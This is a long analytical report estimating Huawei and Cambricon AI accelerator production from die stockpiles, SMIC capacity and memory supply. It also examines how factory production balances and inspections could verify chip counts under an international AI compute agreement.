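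Huawei's bank of TSMC dies was large enough to cover its Ascend production in both 2024 and 2025. On SemiAnalysis's figures, the chips from those years contained about two million dies, and making them would have used 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Even then, Huawei would have had about 400,000 TSMC dies left without any from SMIC, China's main foundry. Shipments alone are therefore almost no guide to how much SMIC could produce.

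TechInsights opened samples of the 910C and examined the dies, whose markings and construction can identify the manufacturer. Epoch AI reports that the teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. But a laboratory can open only a few chips, and others may contain SMIC dies, so a teardown can't show what share of the 910C's processor dies each foundry made.

McGuire suspects that SMIC made few 910-series dies or none. He points out that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip for 2026, has a lower rated speed than the 910C, which would be odd if SMIC could already make the older chip in large numbers. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation, that Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because it now depended on SMIC and smaller dies give a better yield.

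### What SMIC can make

The effect of die size on yield follows from a simple model in which defects fall at random on the wafer:

Yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI uses the relationship between die size and yield to compare a Huawei phone processor with a large AI die. If the 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%, an 800-square-millimetre die made on the same line has a yield of 12%. At the same defect rate, the yield is about 18% for the 910C's die and 35% for the 950's. A wafer also holds more of the smaller 950 dies, about 137, so it produces about 48 good ones, compared with 14 for the 910C. The 70% yield is an assumption, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields.

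Patel and colleagues give what they describe as a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that a planned fivefold expansion over two years would bring SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm output to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000.

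The table shows how much of either capacity Huawei would have needed if SMIC had made every die for the 805,000 chips of 2025. It assumes that 80% of packages worked.

| Die yield | Wafers needed | Share of 45,000 a month | Share of 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 131,000 | 24% | 55% |
| 30% | 79,000 | 15% | 33% |
| 50% | 47,000 | 9% | 20% |

Even the worst case uses just over half of the smaller capacity. SMIC may not be able to spare that much, because the same lines also make Huawei's phone processors, which are smaller and waste less silicon.

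Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". At 77 dies per wafer, even a perfect yield would give only about 1.5 million a month. 3DTested's figure of several million a year is realistic.

Their article also gives both 1.175 million and about 1.5 million as the number of chips Huawei could have made in 2025 with enough memory. Huawei shipped 805,000, so it would have stored enough dies for another 370,000 to 700,000 chips.

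### How long the imported memory lasted

In 2024 Huawei could still import high-bandwidth memory, but its output was limited by the supply of processor dies because SMIC was struggling to get production going. By the end of 2025, memory had replaced dies as the main constraint.

The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. They put Samsung's direct deliveries at 11.4 million stacks and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses.

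This stockpile also explains part of the memory that Epoch AI couldn't trace in 2024. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $10 to $20 per gigabyte, 13 million stacks would have cost $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion. The untraced third of that year's market was worth about $6 billion.

To work out how much was left for 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages worked. It then subtracts the memory used in late 2024 and in 2025 by about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs:

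- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks
- Already used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks
- Left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 280,000 910Cs

Small changes in the assumptions change this result a lot. The remaining memory would be enough for only 150,000 chips at a packaging yield of 70%, but 410,000 at 90%. The starting date matters even more. If all the chips that SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 used memory from the same 13 million stacks, Huawei had enough left for only about 36,000 910Cs. That would fit the forecast by Patel and colleagues that foreign memory would run out around the end of 2025.

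### The chips of 2026

Huawei avoided part of the shortage by designing a chip around more plentiful memory. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR is for the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the whole prompt and computing speed matters more than memory speed. The 950DT has faster memory and suits training and generating answers.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. The table's H100-equivalents are calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

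| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably ordinary low-power memory made in China | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Imported stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The largest row is based on a production target of 750,000 reported by Tom's Hardware, which expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year.

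Analysts disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR has. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reported Huawei's statement that the 950 would have high-bandwidth memory of its own design. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR has it, because the chip's memory is only half as fast as the 910C's and, in what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor. If Epoch AI is right, a count based on high-bandwidth memory would miss half of the Ascends made in 2026.

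Huawei's revenue offers a rough check on estimates of its chip output. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's AI processors brought in $7.5 billion in 2025 and should bring in about $12 billion in 2026. Dividing these figures by Epoch AI's chip counts gives about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. A fall in revenue per chip would be surprising, because the price of the 950PR reportedly rose by about 20%, and Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. Either Huawei sold fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks it made, or it kept many for its own data centres, where they might not count as sales.

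### Eight months from wafer to chip

SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer, and packaging and assembly take two more, according to a JP Morgan estimate described by 3DTested. Tom's Hardware puts the whole process at about three months for similar technology at TSMC. By the JP Morgan estimate, an Ascend finished in December 2026 started as a wafer in about April, and wafers started later count toward 2027 output.

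The delay also means that many chips are always partway through production. If Huawei makes 750,000 950PRs a year at a steady rate, the factories hold about 500,000 chips' worth of unfinished wafers and packages at any moment. With a three-month cycle, they would hold fewer than 190,000 chips' worth.

JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 suggests that the supply of dies could again limit output. The bank expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 square millimetres each. An Ascend 950 uses about 800 square millimetres of silicon, so that would be enough for 700,000 to 740,000 Ascend 950s before packaging losses, whereas Epoch AI's estimate requires about 1.07 million.

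Huawei may soon depend less on SMIC. It is adding two fabrication plants, although who owns them is unclear. Tom's Hardware says they could eventually exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Once such plants are running, the number of Ascend dies China can make can't be estimated from SMIC's capacity alone.

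### Chinese and smuggled memory through 2028

Two companies make high-bandwidth memory for Huawei in China: CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, and the much smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses this estimate and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other designers compete for it.

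These are year-end rates, and Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished accelerator. Multiplying the year-end monthly capacity by 12 and ignoring the delay would give about 960,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, four times Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000.

Smuggled memory is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI starts from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supplied Chinese buyers with restricted stacks. It attributes unusually high revenue to smuggling, converts that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. This yields enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Revenue can also rise for legitimate reasons, and Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route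 had closed, though they thought others might exist.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That is only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which includes chips made with memory from all sources, because the foreign stockpile will be gone by 2028. The projection leaves out chips with ordinary memory, like the 950PR.

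Epoch AI compares this domestic supply with Nvidia's production to show what holds Huawei back.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028 Huawei would have far more memory, but its chips would have much less computing power per gigabyte than Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

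### The case that output is growing faster

Forecasters have already underestimated how well Huawei could adapt. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. They said Huawei couldn't make even a million without more foreign memory, and they dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading models. Their forecast for high-bandwidth memory is close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips. But if the 950PR uses ordinary Chinese memory and Huawei meets its target, Chinese memory will support about 990,000 chips, more than three times their forecast.

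McGuire was also cautious, and in December 2025 he deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000 chips for that year, double the highest public estimates he knew of. SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of almost exactly 800,000 three months earlier.

Chinese chipmakers are planning more factories. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has joined SMIC's effort to make advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that CXMT is preparing a plant in Shanghai two to three times the size of its headquarters site, and that YMTC, which until now has made flash storage, plans to give about half of a new plant to working memory. Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of high-bandwidth memory stacks a year with less than half of its memory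 wafers if it converted the production lines.

The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei will start selling the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year. It also reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If DeepSeek receives these chips early in 2027 while other customers also get large deliveries, Epoch AI's estimate is probably too low.

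These signs are weaker evidence for output before 2027. The new memory plants shouldn't reach volume production until that year, and SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that CXMT will still put only 13% of its wafers into high-bandwidth memory. A launch date doesn't indicate volume either. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that when Huawei announced the new schedule in September 2026, it admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. The largest system it had announced for the 950 links 8,192 chips, but the one it showed publicly that July had 1,024.

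The faster view is therefore most convincing for the years after 2027. In Epoch AI's own optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least 12 times what Epoch AI projects for 2028.

### What the data centres can confirm

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few places where outsiders can look for Ascend chips after delivery. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of IT power. As with the American sites, the estimate starts from cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

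The first building was running by June 2025, with an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second had opened by May 2026 and a third by August, when coloured streaks in the images showed that its cooling fans were turning. Epoch AI expects a fourth by the end of December, which would bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI believes the site uses both 910Bs and 910Cs. Depending on the mix, 81,000 H100-equivalents could mean anywhere from about 100,000 chips to more than 230,000. For a later building designed for 100,000 chips, Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks will be in use. That is the reported average for the surrounding district, and the figure for a single building could be quite different.

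Horinger's current capacity does little to narrow the estimates of Huawei's total output, because it is compatible with both high and low ones. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 710,000 H100-equivalents, and the site's capacity equals 11% of that. The lowest published figures are the Financial Times's 200,000 910Bs for 2024 and the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips for 2025. If all the 2025 chips were 910Cs, these add up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger would then hold a little over a third of them, which is high for one site but possible.

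In September 2026, Huawei made a claim that covers more chips, saying that customers had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes". City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both report the claim. Huawei's standard super-node links 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would contain 384,000 910Cs.

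That is more than the Commerce Department's 200,000 and the roughly 50,000 910Cs of 2024 combined. For all these figures to be right, Huawei must have delivered at least 134,000 more in the first nine months of 2026. This is possible, since Epoch AI expects 430,000 for the full year. Huawei's statement therefore makes the lowest estimates less likely but doesn't rule them out, and only if the statement is accurate and every system is full size.

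### Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu

Unlike Huawei, Cambricon publishes unit totals. It made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, so its stock grew by about 10,000. Epoch AI calculates from the growth rates in Cambricon's annual report that the company made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. Over the two years, Cambricon sold roughly 3,700 more units than it made, which must have come from stock made before 2024.

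For 2024, Epoch AI counts all 25,000 units Cambricon made as Siyuan 590 accelerators and the other 14,000 it sold as small chips for other devices. This split is consistent with one customer's purchases. Cambricon earned 79% of its revenue that year from a single buyer, widely thought to be ByteDance, and separate reports say ByteDance bought about 20,000, or 80%, of the accelerators.

Cambricon's figures can also be used to check JP Morgan's forecasts. 3DTested reports that the bank expected SMIC to supply Cambricon with 25,000 to 30,000 large dies in 2025. Cambricon sold about 110,000 accelerators. JP Morgan counts dies as if each measured 700 square millimetres. Even if each accelerator contained only one die of half that size, the forecast supply would have been enough for only about half of those sales. Unless Cambricon used dies it had stockpiled earlier, JP Morgan may have underestimated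 SMIC's output for Huawei as well.

Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The article cites low yields at SMIC and scarce memory as obstacles. Epoch AI's assumptions leave a quarter of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory for all designers other than Huawei. Each Siyuan 590 uses 80 gigabytes, so that quarter would supply only about 85,000 chips, and Cambricon would need imported memory to come near its target.

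Epoch AI reports that Alibaba and Baidu are also increasing production of their own accelerators, but its sales data cover only two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon.

The memory stockpile gives a rough idea of how many such chips could exist. If Huawei took 80% of the 13 million stacks, other Chinese designers had 2.6 million. Cambricon's sales in 2024 and 2025 would have used about 850,000 of these, assuming five stacks per chip and the same packaging losses. The remaining 1.75 million could supply about 280,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each for Alibaba, Baidu and all the smaller designers combined. The number could be higher if these designers had bought memory earlier or used other types, or lower if much of the stockpile is still in storage.

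## Whether factory records could replace sales records under an agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI computing power could let inspectors see the records of every factory that makes AI chips. Inspectors would then see figures that the companies know but outsiders have to guess, such as how many Ascend dies passed SMIC's tests and how much imported memory Huawei has left. They wouldn't need a sale, a price or a customs entry, so they could count a TPU that Google keeps for itself as easily as a GPU that Nvidia sells.

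Inspectors would also have to decide whether to believe the factory's figures. A company could keep working chips out of the count by recording them as faulty. Inspectors can make this harder with a production balance, which compares what entered the factory with its good output, scrap and stock. Some of these figures come from suppliers and customers, so a false entry has to agree with records that the factory doesn't control.

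### From wafers to shipped chips

The plant in the table and all its figures are hypothetical. It makes processor dies, joins each one to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and declares one million good chips for the year. The example assumes that the plant had the same amount of unfinished work at the start and end of the year.

| Entry | Declared number | What inspectors could compare it with |
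|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 25,500 | Purchases of blank wafers, machine logs |
| Wafers scrapped | 500 | The scrapped wafers |
| Dies on finished wafers, at 60 each | 1,500,000 | The chip's layout |
| Good dies, at a 70% yield | 1,050,000 | Test results and the 450,000 rejects |
| Good dies added to the die bank | 20,000 | A count of the stock |
| Packages started | 1,030,000 | Interposers and substrates used |
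| Memory stacks received | 6,240,000 | The suppliers' delivery records |
| Memory stacks added to stock | 60,000 | A count of the stock |
| Failed packages | 30,000 | The failed packages |
| Good chips | 1,000,000 | Final test results and serial numbers |
| Chips added to stock | 40,000 | A count of the stock |
| Chips shipped | 960,000 | Customers' receipts |

Several of these entries can be checked against one another. The 1,030,000 packages should have used 6,180,000 memory stacks, which equals the number the plant received minus the number it stored. The good dies must equal those the plant packaged plus those it stored, and the good chips must equal those it shipped plus those it kept.

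A dishonest plant could record 75,000 working dies as rejects and package them in secret, and every total in its accounts would still agree. To catch this, inspectors need evidence that the plant can't rewrite, such as the memory suppliers' delivery records or the rejected dies themselves. A foundry's lot records would help them decide which dies to ask for.

### How many chips a false yield could hide

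Suppose inspectors have counted the wafers correctly but know the die yield only to within five percentage points. The plant declares 70%, but the true figure could be as high as 75%. The number of chips it could hide is then:

Hidden chips = dies on finished wafers × error in die yield × packaging yield

- Yield known to within five points: 1,500,000 × 0.05 × 0.97 ≈ 73,000 chips
- Yield known to within half a point: 1,500,000 × 0.005 × 0.97 ≈ 7,300 chips

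Outsiders can estimate yields much less precisely. Epoch AI's range for die yields on advanced processes goes up to 85%, which is 15 points above the declared figure. If the true yield were that high, about 218,000 chips could be hidden.

Hidden chips also need memory. Packaging another 75,000 dies would take an extra 450,000 memory stacks, equal to about 7% of the number the plant reports receiving. If the suppliers' records are accurate to within 1%, at most 62,400 stacks could be missing from the count, enough for about 10,100 working chips. Because each chip needs both a die and memory, the lower of the two limits applies. The table shows the most chips the plant could hide with each combination of evidence.

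| Accuracy of the memory count | Yield known to within five points | Yield known to within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| No memory count | 73,000 | 7,300 |
| Within 1% | 10,100 | 7,300 |
| Within 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These limits assume that every hidden chip has the usual six memory stacks. A plant that used three per chip could hide twice as many chips with the same amount of missing memory, and this check would not detect chips made with ordinary memory. Inspectors also have to count the parts in storage. If they relied on the plant's own stock figures, the plant could use the 60,000 stored stacks and half of the stored dies to make about 9,700 more chips.

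Inspectors can't use memory deliveries to detect a working chip that the plant has recorded as a failed package, because the records already account for its die and memory. The example plant could hide up to 30,000 chips this way. Counting broken and defective chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction would help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes this rule.

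Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty about a plant's yield from five percentage points to half a point by retesting rejected dies. If the plant has understated its yield by five points, one in six of its 450,000 declared rejects either works or is missing. Inspectors who asked to see 30 rejects at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works or is missing. For an understatement of half a point, they would need to ask for about 180 to have a 95% chance. They would first have to agree with the plant on what counts as a reject, since designers sometimes sell partly faulty dies as weaker chips.

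Small misstatements add up over time. Honest errors may go in either direction, but a plant that hid 7,300 chips every year would have hidden 36,500 after five years.

Even 1,000 hidden chips could matter under a strict agreement. MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires countries to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would take about 12 days. A production balance accurate to 0.1% would be excellent for a baseline inventory, but it couldn't rule out a secret cluster big enough to break this agreement.

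### What verification researchers propose

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes something close to a full production balance, adapting nuclear safeguards to cutting-edge chip factories. Each factory would report its AI chips and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would check the factory's design, look for undeclared machines and signs of diversion, and monitor the gates, while instruments on the production line took separate readings. Baker presents this as a hypothetical example, not a policy recommendation.

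Checks at factory gates would probably be less useful for chips than they were for missiles, because a thousand unmounted chips would fit in a suitcase. According to MIRI's draft, a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles leaving former missile plants.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes counting chips on the production lines of high-end fabs and then tracking the wafers and dies from company to company. Packaging takes place at more sites than fabrication, so whoever last held a missing wafer or die would be responsible for it. A directory would link each chip's unique number to its final owner.

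Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest a rougher check in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors could use a fab's floor area, or its number of lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), to estimate the most chips it could make. This limit is often far above the number of AI chips the fab actually makes, because the same machines also make phone processors and fabs don't always run at full capacity.

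Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate fab inspections, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. They rate tracking raw materials and components as only moderately feasible and expect it to take one to three years. HBM should be easier to track than most components because few companies make it.

MIRI's draft would require monitoring of memory and processor die production, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant where tracking wasn't feasible would have to stop making AI chips. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex, and Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking production to later research. Neither specifies how precisely a plant would have to prove its yield.

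Researchers also disagree about whether an agreement needs a record of each chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want owners to declare their large clusters and inspectors to check for undeclared ones. They consider a register of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. Without one, inspectors would have to rely more on searching for hidden clusters.

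*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections. A register can track only the chips a factory declared, so it can't reveal any the factory left out.

Other recent work suggests that a register is practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares one to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material and rates it as feasible in the near term. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that foundries such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung already see much of their customers' designs. It proposes using this knowledge to check whether chips are improving, but inspectors could also use it to tell accelerator wafers from phone wafers.

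### How many factories inspectors would have to cover

The proposals give very different numbers of fabs, mostly because they count different things.

| Proposal | Number of fabs | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Two or three | Fabs likely to run TSMC's 5 nm process |
| Scher and Thiergart | Fewer than 20 | Fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips |
| Shavit | Fewer than two dozen | Fabs able to make chips at 14 nm or finer, as of 2023 |

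MIRI uses the smallest count, two or three fabs, to show how concentrated production is, and its draft would monitor every AI chip factory. Inspectors who visited only those fabs would miss SMIC's 7 nm lines and any Ascend dies made there. Shavit's count is a safer starting point because it includes older processes, but it is out of date and omits newer plants such as Huawei's.

A production balance also needs records from memory and packaging plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor, partly because, by their count, only three companies make HBM and no other company offers advanced packaging on a scale comparable to TSMC's. Their count leaves out Huawei's suppliers, CXMT and XMC, and Intel may eventually become an alternative to TSMC for packaging.

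*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the number of chip factories small, or at least allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept verification. This would limit the number of new factories, but it wouldn't give inspectors access to the ones China already has.

### Whether inspectors could recover past output

Monitoring that starts today can't count the chips that factories have already made. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many of the hundreds of thousands of accelerators already sold. Scher and Thiergart also expect the first count to be difficult, because millions of chips exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. They think new laws and the small number of producers would help governments find a significant share of the chips.

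MIRI's more optimistic draft gives countries 120 days to find and register their clusters, using sales records, mandatory reports and police investigations. According to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips should be fairly easy to find, but it is uncertain whether those with 1,000 would be, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Part of the disagreement comes from failing to separate how many chips were made, who owns them and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners but had located only 15% of them in specific data centres. Epoch AI has since mapped more data centres, but its map still leaves out about half of the world's operating AI computing power.

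Old factory records could show how many chips were made, if companies have kept them. Inspectors could add up past test results and memory deliveries, but they couldn't retest rejects that a plant threw away years ago. If all 20.2 million chips had come from plants like the one in the example, an uncertainty of five percentage points in yield would mean inspectors could miss about 1.5 million more. Memory records accurate to within 1% would reduce that to about 200,000.

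Yield figures from before an agreement existed are somewhat more believable, because companies had less reason to falsify them. The customer names are less reliable, since TSMC's records could give the right number of Ascend dies but list them under Sophgo, which ordered them for Huawei.

### The American foundry rule of 2025

Some chip factories must already by law report on AI chips. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export rule for foundries and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), says the rule aims to prevent diversion to China.

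Foundries had found it hard to tell whether a customer's chip fell under the export controls, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). BIS's rule requires a foundry or packaging company that wants to export certain advanced logic chips to treat them as restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise.

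Companies can overcome this presumption in three ways, some of which depend on who designed or packaged the chip. PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare* explains that the rule names an initial group of approved designers and packaging companies, whose statements about a chip can lift the presumption. The rule also has a category of "authorized" designers, which face more checks. Foundries that make restricted chips for authorized designers must send the bureau quarterly reports of exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, the first of which was due on 31 May 2025.

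The quarterly reports don't have to include chips from approved designers. If Google or Amazon has approved status, the in-house programmes that are hardest to count from sales could be missing from these reports too.

The reports should also cover fewer designers over time. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, from 13 April 2026 the rule lets a designer keep authorized status for only 180 days after applying for approval. A designer that applied that day would lose the status by 10 October. If the bureau approved it, its chips would no longer appear in the reports, and if not, the foundry would again have to treat them as restricted.

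The rule probably left gaps in the controls as well, since the newer export rule that McGuire described is meant to close loopholes.

The quarterly reports would supply some of the figures for chips shipped, the last line of a production balance. Inspectors would still need figures for wafers, yields, scrap, stock and memory. They would also need an agreement to share the information, because the reports go to the American government. Still, the rule shows that a government can make foundries and packaging companies classify chips and report where they send them.

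### Trade secrets, hidden production and missing chips

A foundry has good reason to keep its yields secret, since a rival could use them to judge how well a process works and a customer could use them to bargain over prices. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting inspectors' access. Baker and colleagues describe computers, secured by both sides, that take in confidential data and release only a small result, such as whether a party has complied. They designed these mainly for records of how companies use AI chips, but such a computer could also check a production balance without revealing the yield. Inspectors would still have to examine scrap and stock in person, because the computer can't detect false entries.

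A secret fab is a less immediate worry. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to hide. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, could help prevent covert production for years. Tracking them works less well in China, where SMIC makes 7 nm chips with older machines.

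Secret production in a declared factory is more plausible. The factory could run accelerator wafers among its phone processor wafers, and at the example plant's yield, 1,000 wafers would produce 42,000 good dies. To catch this, inspectors would need to know which designs the factory printed on all its wafers, including those for phones. This would reveal information about many companies that don't make AI chips. Inspectors could limit the intrusion by checking a random sample of the phone wafers.

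Stored dies can make a count wrong long after the factory made them, as Huawei's Taiwanese die bank did. Under an agreement, every die bank would have to be counted and sealed at the start. Nuclear inspectors already have more than 23,000 seals in place, according to a passage quoted in MIRI's draft. If a company failed to declare a die bank, the foundry's old delivery records could show that the dies existed, and monitoring memory deliveries would limit how many large accelerators the company could make from them.

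Output records also don't show where a chip is now. Broadcom's records may show that it delivered a TPU to Google, but Google could have moved or resold it since. Under MIRI's draft, countries would update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days and normally give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check a random sample of serial numbers. If 1% of the chips in a register were missing, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% were missing, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

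### Access in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China

Koopmanschap and Barten judge only whether monitoring is technically possible and leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems aside. Both these problems and the records that inspectors would need differ from place to place.

| Place | Main records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's wafers, die tests and packaging | Its disputed status, which complicates joining a treaty |
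| South Korea | HBM deliveries from SK Hynix and Samsung, and Samsung's processor dies | Samsung makes both memory and processors |
| United States | Designers' deliveries, Micron's memory, and TSMC's and Intel's American factories | Private companies' legal rights and trade secrets |
| China | SMIC's dies, CXMT's and XMC's memory, and Huawei's chips | One government has authority over the whole chain |

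Taiwan matters most because TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators outside China. MIRI's draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and open to inspections, much as it already follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing would want the inspections but might object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a separate party.

South Korea's records would give inspectors a separate check on Taiwan's. If TSMC understated its output for a customer, SK Hynix's memory deliveries could reveal it, and the two companies answer to different governments. Samsung's own chips would be harder to check, because one company could supply both the processor dies and the memory.

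The United States has opened private companies to inspection before. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and nuclear regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Wasil and colleagues note that chemical weapons inspectors also review factories' records. A production balance would require nearly the same kind of review. A similar law for chips would have to cover designers such as Google and Broadcom as well as factories, because the designers' records show who received the chips.

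A memory count would be weaker evidence in China than in Taiwan, because the Chinese government could order SMIC, CXMT and Huawei to report matching figures if it wanted to hide Ascend chips. To reach the same confidence, inspectors would need to retest more dies, count more stock and spend more time in the factories. China could reasonably complain of unequal treatment. It would also be revealing SMIC's yields, which Washington could use to judge how well US export controls were working.

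Under MIRI's draft agreement, AI chip sales between member countries would have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. China could gain access to TSMC-made chips in exchange for opening its factories to inspection. As Chinese production grew, this access would be worth less to China, and there would be more factories to inspect.
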